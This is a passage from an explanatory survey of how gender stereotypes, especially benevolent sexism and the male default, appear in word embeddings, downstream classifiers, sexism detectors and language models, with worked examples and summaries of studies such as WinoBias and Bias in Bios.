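The embeddings associate women with sweetness and fragility in 1910 and 1950, and with looking after others in 1990. Both descriptions fit benevolent sexism. The full lists also include words that fit less well, such as "tasteless" in 1950 and "morbid" in 1990, and Garg and colleagues warn against reading much into the rank of a single word.

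The trends for groups of words are more dependable. The gender associations of adjectives changed most between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement in the United States. From 1960 to 1990, adjectives for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", slowly became more associated with women, at a rate that would have made them neutral soon after 2020. Adjectives for appearance, such as "attractive", "ugly" and "fashionable", showed no significant trend over the same years, though with only four decades to compare, a slow change could have gone undetected.

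### "People" and "men"

Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, tested the idea that a person is a man by default. In a fastText embedding trained on more than 630 billion words of web text, they measured the cosine similarity of 30 words for people (such as "person", "someone" and "humanity") to 38 words for women and 36 for men. The words for people were closer to the words for men. The difference in cosine was 0.017, a medium effect size (0.47).

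The use of "he" and "man" for people in general might have produced the result by itself, but the result held when Bailey and colleagues removed such words. It also held in a GloVe embedding and in one trained on medical text. This is some of the best evidence that the male default exists in text on a large scale, beyond the habit of writing "female scientist".

As a result, they expected stereotypes to be lopsided. If "man" means a person, words for men should share contexts with any human trait, while words for women should share them only with stereotypically female traits. They found this pattern with two lists of traits and one of verbs. Words for women were closer to traits such as "compassionate" than to traits such as "brave", while words for men showed no significant difference.

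Charlesworth and colleagues had reported that the stereotypes they measured were balanced, with neither half of a WEAT result dominating. The two findings are compatible because the researchers divided the result differently. Bailey and colleagues separated the women's words from the men's. In the invented example above, the total of 0.10 then comes entirely from the women's words, since "he" and "him" average zero. Charlesworth and colleagues measured how much closer home was to women (0.30 against 0.25) and how much closer work was to men (0.25 against 0.20). Each gap is 0.05, so the same result looks perfectly balanced. An ordinary WEAT score combines the two halves, so it does not show this difference.

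A second disagreement, about whether trait words lie closer to men or to women, is harder to resolve. Bailey and colleagues found that 538 words for human traits lay closer to men overall, and took this as evidence that men are the default. Charlesworth and colleagues found that 76% of their traits lay closer to women, and suggested that this was also because men are the default, since women, as the exception, need more description. Because the same explanation is used for opposite results, neither result gives it much support. The studies used different corpora and different gender words (one study's list included "mommy" and "grandma"), so the conflict may lie in the methods. Whichever result is right, the general lean of trait words towards one gender is weak evidence about how people think.

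### A bias that survives shuffling

Caliskan and colleagues reported another sign of a male default in the GloVe embedding. Of the 100 most frequent words, 93% were closer to words for men than to words for women. The share fell to 77% for the top 1,000 words, 65% for the top 10,000 and 55% for the top 100,000.

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*, Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023) shuffled the words of a corpus at random, which destroys every real association but keeps each word's frequency the same. Frequent words still scored as closer to men, both with GloVe and with skip-gram, a common form of word2vec. With GloVe, rare words also tended to score as closer to women. Shuffled text has no real gender associations to measure, so part of a word's gender bias score comes from the method.

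Caliskan and colleagues found the same slope, steepest among the most common words. Much of the top 100 must be words such as "the" and "of", which have no obvious gendered meaning. The 77% may partly reflect a real male default, but we can't tell how much without a shuffled version of the same corpus.

Word frequency is less likely to explain the association between pleasant words and women. Caliskan and colleagues report that frequent words tend to be more pleasant, with a correlation of 0.23. If frequency pushes words towards men, it should push pleasant words towards men as well, yet they lean towards women, so the artefact would mask this association rather than create it. Dominant words also tend to be pleasant, so they may be more frequent too, and frequency could account for some of their closeness to men.

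Bailey and colleagues checked that men's words were not significantly more frequent than women's in their corpus, which rules out one possible cause. But the artefact depends on the frequency of the word being scored, and "people" and "someone" are very common words. Their finding that women's words lie closer to female traits than to male ones is safer, because it compares one set of traits with another and would hold unless words for male traits were much more common than words for female traits.

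### Whether "attractive" crowds out "professional"

The remark by Bolukbasi and colleagues that "attractive" could harm women if it weakens their link with "professional" is easiest to examine with counts. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 descriptive words about women and 1,000 about men, and "professional" makes up 20 of the women's words and 40 of the men's. The PMI of "professional" with women is

$$\log_2\frac{20/2000}{(60/2000)\times(1000/2000)}=\log_2 0.667=-0.585$$

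The word occurs with women at two-thirds of the rate that chance would give. Now suppose that writers add 100 words about women's looks and remove nothing:

$$\log_2\frac{20/2100}{(60/2100)\times(1100/2100)}=\log_2 0.636=-0.652$$

The association between women and "professional" has weakened, although the corpus calls women "professional" as many times as before. The men's PMI rises from 0.415 to 0.485 even though the text about men is unchanged. If writers also added 100 words about men's looks, the women's PMI would return to −0.585, so the damage comes from the imbalance, not from the compliments themselves.

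Adding a tenth to the text about women has a modest effect, moving "professional" from 67% of the chance rate to 64%. "Kind", "clumsy" and every other word whose counts stay the same would also lose 0.067 in PMI. The loss is larger if remarks about looks replace other words. If the 100 new words displaced a tenth of everything else, leaving 18 uses of "professional", its PMI would be −0.688.

A word's cosine similarity to one adjective can rise without its similarity to another falling. If "attractive" is (1, 0, 0), "professional" is (0, 1, 0) and "woman" is (0.3, 0.2, 0.93), the cosines of "woman" with the two adjectives are about 0.3 and 0.2. If training moves "woman" to (0.4, 0.2, 0.89), its cosine with "attractive" rises to about 0.4 while its cosine with "professional" stays at about 0.2, because the third number falls to compensate. A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, so many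 more of them can compensate in this way. The two similarities could even rise together, since "attractive" also describes salaries and job offers, and text about those may well contain "professional" too.

The historical studies bear on this, though they measured women's association with a word relative to men's. Garg and colleagues found that women became more closely associated with competence words, while their association with appearance words stayed the same. *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time* (Jones, Amin and colleagues, 2019) found something similar in books published from 1800 to 2000. Women became more closely associated with careers, but their association with family hardly changed. One association can therefore grow without the other shrinking. That doesn't rule out crowding, since "professional" might have become associated with women faster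 in a corpus with less about their looks. Whether praise of women's looks weakens their other associations has to be measured for each pair of words and each corpus.

### Mirror or distortion

Embeddings reflect the gender makeup of occupations fairly well. Garg and colleagues found that the share of women in each occupation in 2015 accounted for half of the variation in occupations' gender scores in the Google News embedding (*r*² = 0.499). Occupations with equal numbers of men and women scored close to zero. In the embeddings for separate decades, the average score moved towards women from the 1950s to the 1990s, as more women entered the occupations. Reporting bias reverses this relationship in some counts of marked phrases, but it did not do so in these embeddings.

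The embedding's scores also reflect stereotypes that differ from actual employment. Online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female an occupation was accounted for 66% of the variation in the scores, compared with 45% for employment in the same set of occupations. Garg and colleagues then used employment to predict the embedding's scores and, separately, the workers' ratings, and found that the errors in the two predictions had a correlation of 0.81. Where the embedding scored an occupation as more female than employment predicted, the workers tended to do the same. In the preprint of *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, employment no longer significantly predicted the scores once they accounted for the stereotype ratings.

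That looks like strong evidence that text carries stereotypes and not just statistics, but imprecise measurement could account for part of it. A census category may not match what people mean by a job title, and the census figures are for the United States in one year, while the news articles came from a longer period. A precise measure tends to predict better than a rough one, even if the rough one measures the true cause. The raters also read the news, so they and the embedding may have learned from similar text.

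In the decade-by-decade embeddings, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to words for men than to words for women. The cause could be the male default, the greater attention writers gave to men at work, or, in part, the frequency artefact.

Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, compared places instead of occupations. They trained separate embeddings on English-language tweets from 2018 for 99 countries, the US states and Washington, D.C. Countries where words about government lay closer to words for women tended to have more women in politics (*R*² = 0.28). The word most strongly related to a country's overall gender gap was "pretty", and gaps were larger where it lay closer to words for women (*R*² = 0.19).

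That result may not reflect benevolent sexism, because the study tested a great many words against 18 measures of inequality, and one word had to rank first. "Pretty" also means "fairly", as in "pretty good", and an embedding with one vector per word can't separate the two meanings. English-language tweets are also not a fair sample of what people write in most of the 99 countries. The study suggests that embeddings pick up real differences between societies, but it is weak evidence about any particular word.

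An embedding therefore seems to distort the world less than marked phrases do, but more than a census would. Researchers can estimate the distortion for jobs because employment figures exist. There are no such figures for warmth or beauty, so researchers can only compare one corpus with another, or an embedding with survey responses. The surveys agree with embeddings much less closely on traits than on jobs. Garg and colleagues found significant relationships between embeddings and two surveys of gender stereotypes, from 1977 and 1990, but the *r*² may have been as low as about 0.1.

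### Counts or embeddings

Valentini and Fernandez Slezak also tried a measure based on pointwise mutual information (PMI). Its scores showed no clear dependence on word frequency, though they leaned slightly towards men at every frequency. Researchers can trace a PMI score back to the phrases behind it, which they can't easily do with an embedding's 300 numbers. They can also avoid the worst of the "male nurse" problem by using pronouns as their gender words.

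However, PMI works badly for rare words. If "she" never occurs near "welder" in a small corpus, their PMI is minus infinity, while an embedding can still estimate the association from the similarity between "welder" and "plumber". This second-order association is useful for rare words, but it can also make an embedding associate a word with a gender when no sentence in the corpus links the two.

In *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018), researchers tried to combine the two approaches by using an embedding to smooth the counts of how often words occur together. In one experiment, they added text to a corpus in two steps to make it less biased, and measured how far the scores of neutral occupations moved. The first-order scores moved by 0.044 and then 0.016 on average, and the ordinary embedding scores by 0.037 and 0.012. A measure of what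 is in the text should respond when the text changes, so the larger shifts favour the first-order measure. The margin is narrow, though, and the two scales may not be strictly comparable.

PMI with pronouns is the better first choice for measuring what a corpus contains, while embeddings are useful for rare words and for associations that don't show up in any single phrase. If the goal is to measure what a program has learned, the embedding is the right thing to measure, including its artefacts, because any classifier built on it receives them too. Whether a high score predicts unfair decisions by such a classifier is a separate question.

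### After static embeddings

The embeddings in these studies are static, so each word has the same numbers in every sentence. From about 2018, most language technology replaced them with models such as ELMo and BERT, which compute new numbers for a word each time it appears, as today's large language models also do. Researchers still use static embeddings to study corpora because they take little computation to train and are easy to compare across decades or countries.

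Tests designed for static embeddings must be changed to work on newer models, because a single word without a sentence gives such a model little context. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) tested the same stereotypes as the WEAT by putting its words into simple sentences, such as "she likes science" or "he is interested in art", and scoring them with logarithms of the model's probabilities instead of cosines. This version keeps some of the WEAT's weaknesses, since a score that subtracts one difference from another can still hide whether it comes from the words for women or the words for men.

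The "male nurse" problem changes more, because a static embedding must combine every use of "nurse" into one vector, while a model that reads the whole sentence can represent nurses whom writers call "male" differently from the others.

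## Downstream classifiers: inherited errors and missed compliments

Embeddings matter in practice because developers build other programs on them. A classifier that predicts people's jobs may make more mistakes about women and men who don't fit a stereotype, and one meant to detect sexist text may miss sexism that sounds like praise.

### Pronouns and occupations

In 2018, two groups published tests of coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about people identified only by their occupations. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the pronoun must refer to the physician, whether it is "he" or "she". The set also has easier sentences, such as "The secretary called the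 physician and told him about a new patient", where grammar alone gives the answer.

They tested a program with hand-written rules, a statistical program and a neural network. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of a program's links that are correct with the share of correct links that it finds. A pronoun "fits" a job if most US workers in that job are of the pronoun's gender.

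| Program | Harder sentences, pronoun fits | Harder, doesn't fit | Easier sentences, pronoun fits | Easier, doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 76.7 | 37.5 | 50.5 | 29.2 |
| Statistical | 66.7 | 56.0 | 73.0 | 57.4 |
| Neural | 76.0 | 49.4 | 88.7 | 75.2 |

The gap averages 21.1 points. It is much smaller in ordinary text, where other clues usually make it clear who "she" is. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders throughout a standard test corpus, the neural program's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9.

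Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) wrote a similar set of sentences, called Winogender, for a separate paper with the same main title, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Changing only the pronoun from male to female changed the answer in 68% of sentence pairs for a rule-based program, 28% for a statistical one and 13% for a neural one. Human readers chose the intended answer 94.9% of the time, so the sentences were clear enough.

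Their figures for "manager" show how a distortion can grow between the real world and a program's output. Women were 38.5% of managers in the US, but only 5.18% of mentions of "manager" were female in the gender counts the programs used, which came from web news. None of the three programs treated managers as female. The drop from 38.5% to 5.18% could reflect whom journalists choose to write about, and some of the managers in the news presumably ran sports teams. The drop to zero requires no further bias in the text, because a program that always picks the likelier gender will never pick female when only 5% of mentions are female. It would do the same at 38.5%, so even accurate counts wouldn't have helped.

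To test whether the list caused the bias, Zhao and colleagues made the male and female counts equal for every noun. The statistical program's gap on the harder sentences fell from 9.1 points to 0.2. They had already replaced names in the training text with codes, which made little difference to this program. The neural program used an embedding, and switching to a version corrected with Bolukbasi and colleagues' method reduced its gap from 21.3 points to 7.9. Adding gender-swapped copies of the training text as well reduced it to 1.1. These programs therefore got much of their bias from the list and the embedding, both of which were made from text.

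Descriptions can cause similar errors without any gendered pronoun. In *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, Dawkins (2021) tested a neural program on sentences such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", where "they" must be the nurse. The program got 64.2% right when the adjective described someone in a job associated with women, and 46.8% when it described someone in a job associated with men. The adjectives came from Hoyle and colleagues' lists of words that book authors use for women. Half are favourable, such as "lovely" and "virtuous", and half are unfavourable, such as "hysterical". The scores combine both halves, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from the favourable adjectives.

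Researchers have also tested language models on the 2018 sentences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) that sets built from fixed templates, such as WinoBias, allow precise control but are less varied than natural language. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) used WinoBias and Winogender to measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On WinoBias, Llama-3.1-8B had the worst calibration for female pronouns, and GPT-J-6B was among the best overall. On Winogender, GPT-J-6B had the lowest overall error but did substantially worse with female pronouns. A well-calibrated model can still make more mistakes about women, so these results don't show whether the accuracy gap has closed.

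*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tests ten newer models on a different task, in which the model decides whether a stereotyped phrase refers to a woman or a man. Scores rise as a model assigns more phrases to the gender that doesn't fit the stereotype. Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned feminine phrases to men (0.311) far more than it assigned masculine phrases to women (0.013). Mistral Small 4 was skewed in the opposite direction. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 0.1 on both kinds of phrase, with no significant difference between feminine and masculine phrases. These two models are even-handed but could still rely on stereotypes, because a model that followed every stereotype about both genders would also show no difference.

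### The woman surgeon

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed the first sentence of each, which names the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. For each occupation, they compared the true positive rates for women and men, which are the shares of each group that the classifier labelled correctly. Their simplest classifier, whose only input is which words appear, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons.

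The gap had a correlation of 0.85 with the gender mix of the job across occupations. Men were also at a disadvantage in jobs held mostly by women. The classifier could have learned this from undistorted text. Only 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set were women, and if the training biographies had a similar mix, "she" was evidence against "surgeon".

A gap of this kind can make an imbalance worse. If *W* and *M* are the numbers of women and men in a job, the ratio among those whom the classifier recognises is

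$$\frac{W'}{M'}=\frac{W}{M}\times\frac{\mathrm{TPR}_W}{\mathrm{TPR}_M}$$

Among the surgeons the classifier recognises, the ratio of women to men is (14.6 / 85.4) × (54.5 / 71) = 0.131, so women make up 11.6% of them. If a recruiter used the classifier repeatedly, each time on the people it had recognised in the previous round, women's share would fall to 9.2% after two rounds and 4.4% after five, even if the recognition rates for women and men stayed the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated this process, and in their simulations the gap between those rates also widened as women became rarer.

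These calculations assume that new people enter at every round. Running one classifier repeatedly on the same biographies would change nothing after the first round, since anyone who passed once would pass again. The decline could happen if today's hires influence who enters the profession, or if their biographies become the training data for the next classifier.

Individual words in a woman surgeon's biography can lower the probability that a classifier labels her a surgeon. Suppose a classifier adds up a weight for each word and converts the total *s* into a probability of "surgeon" using 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A woman and a man both operate at a hospital. Her biography mentions that she treats women and has a husband, while his mentions patients and a wife.

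| Part of the biography | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| "operates", "hospital" | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| First name and pronouns | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| "women" or "patients" | −0.4 | 0 |
| "husband" or "wife" | −0.3 | 0 |
| Total | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| Probability of "surgeon" | 45% | 82% |
| Probability without name and pronouns | 62% | 77% |

Deleting the name and pronouns narrows the gap from 37 points to 15. But a developer who deletes these words would normally retrain the classifier, and the remaining words might then gain weight as clues to gender. If the weight for "women" went to −0.6 and the weight for "husband" to −0.5, her probability would drop back to 52%.

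De-Arteaga and colleagues found signs of this in real biographies. Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" narrowed the gaps and hardly affected accuracy. But the gaps still correlated with the gender mix of jobs (0.74), and another classifier correctly predicted a person's gender from the remaining words 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The most predictive words were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". A neural classifier trained without pronouns gave more weight to "women" than one trained with them.

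The classifier also gave a great deal of weight to "she" when the word appeared in a test biography, although the word was never in its training text. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the embedding, which lets a classifier treat a new word like similar words from its training text. A developer who deletes pronouns from the training text therefore also has to delete them from the text the classifier is later used on.

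Reporting bias probably leads to some classifier errors through the word "husband". Wikipedia's editors mention marriage more in articles about women than in articles about men, and if the writers of biographies do the same, they supply a clue to gender that is unrelated to surgery. The word "women" is harder to deal with, because a surgeon who treats breast cancer has good reason to use it, and deleting it would remove information about her work. *Social Norm Bias* (2021) describes a related problem in classifiers that developers have already adjusted for fairness. These classifiers can still penalise individuals for how closely their biographies follow the norms for their gender, even when the results for men and women are equal on average.

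To isolate the effect of the gender words, De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped them in the test biographies, changing "she" to "he", and removed first names. The prediction changed for 5.5% of people with the simplest classifier, 4.6% with the neural one and 12.2% with one that averaged word embeddings. The simplest classifier had labelled some women surgeons as professors or physicians, but recognised them as surgeons after the swap.

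Language models can do this task without training on biographies, but they still make gendered errors. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) put different first names into the same 270 biographies for each occupation. The model was right more often when the name fitted the job's gender stereotype. Only the name changed, so the difference in accuracy is clear evidence that the model used it.

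In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Llama 3.1 identified the jobs of 76.4% of women and 69.2% of men. Women's higher score could reflect the jobs they hold in the data, since some jobs are easier to recognise, so it doesn't show that the problem has reversed. The gap in true positive rates was 6 points overall, but its root mean square across occupations was 28.5. Gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out in a root mean square, so two jobs with gaps of +30 and −20 points average 5 but have a root mean square of about 25. However, the test used a reduced version of the data, and jobs with only a few women or men would produce large gaps by chance.

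*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tested 16 small open models on 30,000 of the biographies, comparing the mix of jobs each model predicted for women with the mix it predicted for men. The gap between the two is easy to misread, because even a perfect classifier would have one, since the actual mix of jobs differs between women and men. One of the smaller gaps, 13.3%, came from a model that got only 28.7% of the jobs right.

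### Sentiment scores

Sentiment classifiers estimate how positive or emotional a text is, and companies use them on reviews and surveys. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) tested 219 competition entries on pairs of sentences such as "This man made me feel angry" and "This woman made me feel angry". Each entry scored either one emotion or valence, which is how positive the feeling is overall. The table shows how many entries consistently gave higher scores to sentences about one gender.

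| What the system scored | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 22 | 9 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 |

Between 73% and 86% of the systems in each task favoured one gender. But the average difference was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and with 1,584 comparisons per system, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The systems in the last column were erratic rather than precise, and most did poorly in the competition. On the four emotions, their scores for paired sentences differed by about 0.04 on average, more than in the other groups, but in both directions.

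More systems gave higher scores for joy and valence to women than to men, which resembles the women-are-wonderful effect. A simple system trained only on the competition's labelled tweets also gave women higher valence, so the tweets alone were enough to produce the pattern. Women's higher anger scores fit a different stereotype, that women are more emotional.

*Good Secretaries, Bad Truck Drivers?* (2019) tested three sentiment classifiers on plain statements of the form "This woman is a pilot". All three had learned from the same film reviews, in which sentences about women were more positive on average. Two scored statements about women higher, by 0.035 and 0.077, but the third, based on BERT, scored statements about men higher, by 0.040. Since the labelled examples were the same, the difference may come from the much larger body of text on which BERT had already trained.

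BERT also scored women higher than men when the sentence ended in "person" instead of a job. This could mean that its favourable associations with women don't extend to women at work, but one control sentence is weak evidence for that. The results for individual jobs don't form a simple pattern. Compared with men in the same job, women scored best as pilots and worst as flight attendants. The two simpler classifiers rated secretaries highly because the reviews they were trained on praised a film called *Secretary*.

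### Whether an embedding's score predicts the errors

Developers could catch such errors early if a test of the embedding, such as the WEAT, predicted them. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this by making embeddings more or less biased, either by removing up to 5% of the training text or by moving words in the finished embedding. They then built classifiers on each version and checked whether the errors rose and fell with the WEAT score.

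For pronouns, the two were moderately correlated in word2vec embeddings but not in fastText, which builds a word partly from fragments of its spelling. For hate speech in English, the direction of the correlation depended on how they had altered the embedding, and in Spanish they found no positive correlation for gender. Results differed even between unaltered embeddings. A detector using fastText was 10 points more precise on hate speech aimed at men than at women, while one using word2vec, trained on the same kind of tweets, was 4 points less precise on hate speech aimed at men.

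Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the embedding and classifier tests often measured different stereotypes. For example, one of the WEAT word lists concerned maths and the arts, while the pronoun test concerned jobs. When they took the words for the embedding test from the classifier's own test data, they found moderate to high correlations in some cases but little or none in others, so the mismatch was only part of the problem.

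Tests of language models have a similar problem. Earlier work had found a strong link between one measure of bias inside a model and the model's errors on a task, with both measured on the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the comparison but took the internal measure from WinoBias, and the link disappeared (*r*² = 0.025). *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) found a correlation of only 0.325 between StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two tests meant to measure gender stereotypes in language models. StereoSet deals mostly with personality, while CrowS-Pairs deals mostly with behaviour. Correcting faulty items and balancing the topics raised the correlation to 0.667. Given how weakly the original tests agree, it isn't surprising that neither predicts downstream errors such as mistakes about surgeons.

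Dawkins's results show that an embedding can improve on one measure without fixing the classifier. She compared the original GloVe embedding with four corrected versions. The last column gives the remaining association between her adjectives and jobs held mostly by women.

| Embedding | Gap with pronouns (points) | Gap with adjectives (points) | Association of adjectives with women's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
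| Original | 29.0 | 17.4 | 0.064 |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues' method | 7.4 | 14.3 | 0.047 |
| GN-GloVe | 2.3 | 18.3 | 0.066 |
| RAN | 19.6 | 10.2 | 0.040 |
| INLP | 10.0 | 22.4 | 0.017 |

GN-GloVe nearly closed the gap with pronouns but did not reduce the gap with adjectives. INLP left the weakest association between the adjectives and women's jobs but had the largest gap with adjectives. Part of the explanation is that the program also used a contextual embedding, which Dawkins left unchanged.

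A classifier learns from its own labelled examples as well as from the embedding. De-Arteaga and colleagues' simplest classifier used no embedding, yet its gender gaps followed the gender mix of jobs about as closely as those of the classifier that averaged embeddings (correlations of 0.85 and 0.86). The usual WEAT score also ignores the size of the associations, which might well affect a classifier.

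Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, studied language models that are fine-tuned, or trained further, for classification. In two tasks, reducing the model's bias before fine-tuning did little to change how the final classifier treated different groups. Bias in the fine-tuning data explained the differences better. But the original training still had some influence, because just changing how often words occurred together in the fine-tuning data didn't work on a model that had already learned from other text. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reviews later work on language models and describes the same pattern, in which a model's bias score can fall without its decisions changing.

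A stereotype in an embedding is therefore a reason to test the classifier, but not a substitute for testing it. The link between the stereotype and the classifier's errors is strongest when both concern the same subject, as when Zhao and colleagues corrected the associations between gender and jobs and then measured errors about gender and jobs.

### Detectors that look for hostility

Sexism detectors learn from text that people have labelled, so they can only learn the distinctions in the labels. Doughman and colleagues list seven such datasets, and only one has a separate label for benevolent sexism. Jha and Mamidi made that dataset in 2017 by adding benevolent examples to an older collection of tweets. It has about 22,000 tweets labelled "benevolent", "hostile" or "others". Most of the other datasets use a single category such as "sexist" or "misogynous".

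A detector that puts all sexism in one category can score well while missing most of the benevolently sexist compliments. Suppose a test set contains 850 hostile posts and 150 benevolent ones, and a detector finds 90% of the hostile posts and 20% of the benevolent ones. It finds 795 of the 1,000 sexist posts, or about 80%, but that overall rate doesn't show that it missed 120 of the benevolent posts.

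The way researchers collect examples can also bias a detector. Jha and Mamidi searched for phrases and hashtags typical of benevolent sexism. A classifier could learn those phrases and do well on similar tweets, but miss a politician's praise of women's tenderness if it is worded differently. In 2021, Samory and colleagues collected tweets containing "call me sexist, but". They found in a pilot study that people tended to assume anything after that phrase was sexist, so the researchers removed it before asking for labels. Their dataset of about 14,000 items also records toxicity separately from sexism, which is useful because a sentence can be sexist without being abusive.

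In *Divided by discipline?*, Dutta, Banducci and Camargo (2024) reviewed 48 studies of online sexism and misogyny from 2012 to 2022. They report that most research has treated sexism as a branch of hate speech and neglected forms that involve no hate. They write that detectors perform impressively overall but overlook subtler sexism.

Hostile sexism probably also contains more obvious clues than benevolent sexism. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' Spanish detector had F1 scores in the high 80s on hate speech against women, but in the low 60s on hate speech against migrants. They suggest that the tweets about women may have contained clearer markers, such as slurs. A benevolently sexist sentence like "Women should be cherished and protected by men" contains no slurs, and its words are all harmless in other contexts.

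People also disagree about such sentences. Doughman and colleagues asked nine graduate students to find generic pronouns, as in "A programmer must always carry his laptop to work", and the students' agreement was 0.75 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). In Khursheed and colleagues' study of parliamentary speeches, the two researchers agreed far less about benevolent sexism. Finding generic pronouns is mostly a matter of grammar, while identifying benevolent sexism requires judging what a speaker assumes.

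Even the examples in guidelines can blur what counts as benevolent sexism. Doughman and colleagues give "They're probably surprised at how smart you are, for a girl" as an example. The sentence compliments one person but assumes that girls in general aren't smart. That is closer to the hostile claim that women are incompetent than to the benevolent sexism Glick and Fiske describe, which sees women as pure and in need of protection. A detector trained on such examples might find backhanded compliments but still miss sincere ones that express benevolent sexism.

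Large language models can follow a written definition, so they depend less on labelled examples. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed many of the sexist speeches in the parliamentary study. Its agreement with the researchers was only moderate for hostile sexism too, so it struggled with more than compliments. Hostility may, however, be harder to detect in polite parliamentary speeches than in tweets.

### What a toxicity filter would leave behind

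Before training a language model, developers often use lists of offensive words or abuse classifiers to remove toxic text from the corpus. If these filters resemble the detectors, they should remove much more hostile sexism than benevolent sexism.

A perfect filter for hostile sexism would remove all 392 parliamentary speeches that Claude marked as hostile. Of the 706 that Claude marked as benevolent, the filter would remove the 212 also marked as hostile and leave the other 494, or 70%. The share of speeches with hostile sexism would fall from 13% to zero, but the share with benevolent sexism would fall only from 24% to 19%.

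This calculation relies on uncertain labels, and a real filter would behave differently. It would probably miss the politer hostile speeches, and it might remove speeches that quote an insult to condemn it. Parliamentary speech is unusually courteous, and a web forum would have a different balance of hostile and benevolent remarks. A direct test would run a working filter over text with separate labels for the two kinds of sexism, such as Jha and Mamidi's tweets, and count how much of each gets through.

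If the prediction is right, filtering makes insults rarer in the training text about women, and praise for their beauty, gentleness and devotion makes up a larger share of what remains.

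## Language models and unstated facts: do they inherit the omissions?

If writers seldom state what readers will assume, a language model trained on their text may learn the exceptions better than the rule. Researchers first tested this with everyday actions and objects, because they could compare the models' answers with the facts.

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) gave BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 unfinished sentences such as "The person is" and compared the scores the models gave different verbs with how often people do each thing in a lifetime. For some common actions, such as eating and blinking, the models came closer to reality than phrase counts did. But they exaggerated the frequency of rare events such as dying even more than the counts did, and their estimates were less accurate overall. BERT may have overestimated dying because it was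 trained partly on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people.

Following a suggestion by Gordon and Van Durme, Shwartz and Choi also tested whether models can learn from disconfirmed expectations, which are statements that something expected did not happen. In one example, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the model has to choose whether she lost her appetite or poured milk in the bowl. The sentence "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite" suggests that most people would have lost theirs. When the models also scored sentences like this, accuracy fell slightly in four of the five models, which were largely insensitive to "not". Such models would probably also fail to infer from "male nurse" that most nurses are women.

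### The colour of a banana

Shwartz and Choi tested colours too, but they took the correct answers from Wikipedia sentences, which have the same reporting bias and mention oddities such as a "blue cat". For *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues instead asked online workers how often each of 521 objects has each of eleven colours. In Google's collection of books, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". On average, writers put a colour before an object's name 5.6% of the time if the object has one typical colour, such as a carrot, and 20.3% of the time if it can be any colour, such as a shirt.

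For objects with one typical colour, the predictions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT had an average correlation of 0.40 with the workers' judgments and 0.63 with phrase counts. The models' predictions therefore matched written descriptions of colour better than they matched what people see. Reporting bias probably doesn't fully explain their poor answers, though. Their correlation with human judgments was hardly better for shirts and cars (0.43), whose colours writers mention far more often.

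Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested much larger models on the same objects in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). The table shows how often each model, after seeing five examples, chose the right colour for an object with one typical colour. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and the parameter counts for GPT-3 are outside estimates.

| Source of the answer | Parameters (billions) | Correct |
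|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts in Google Books | – | 44% |
| GPT-3 Ada | 0.35 | 20% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 | 32% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 | 54% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 | 82% |
| PaLM | 8 | 53% |
| PaLM | 62 | 73% |
| PaLM | 540 | 81% |

The largest models did nearly twice as well as the counts. Their answers also correlated more closely with human judgments than with the counts, while the reverse was true of the smallest models. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) used a model to find an object's likely colours, then recoloured pictures of the object in an unlikely one, such as blue for a strawberry.

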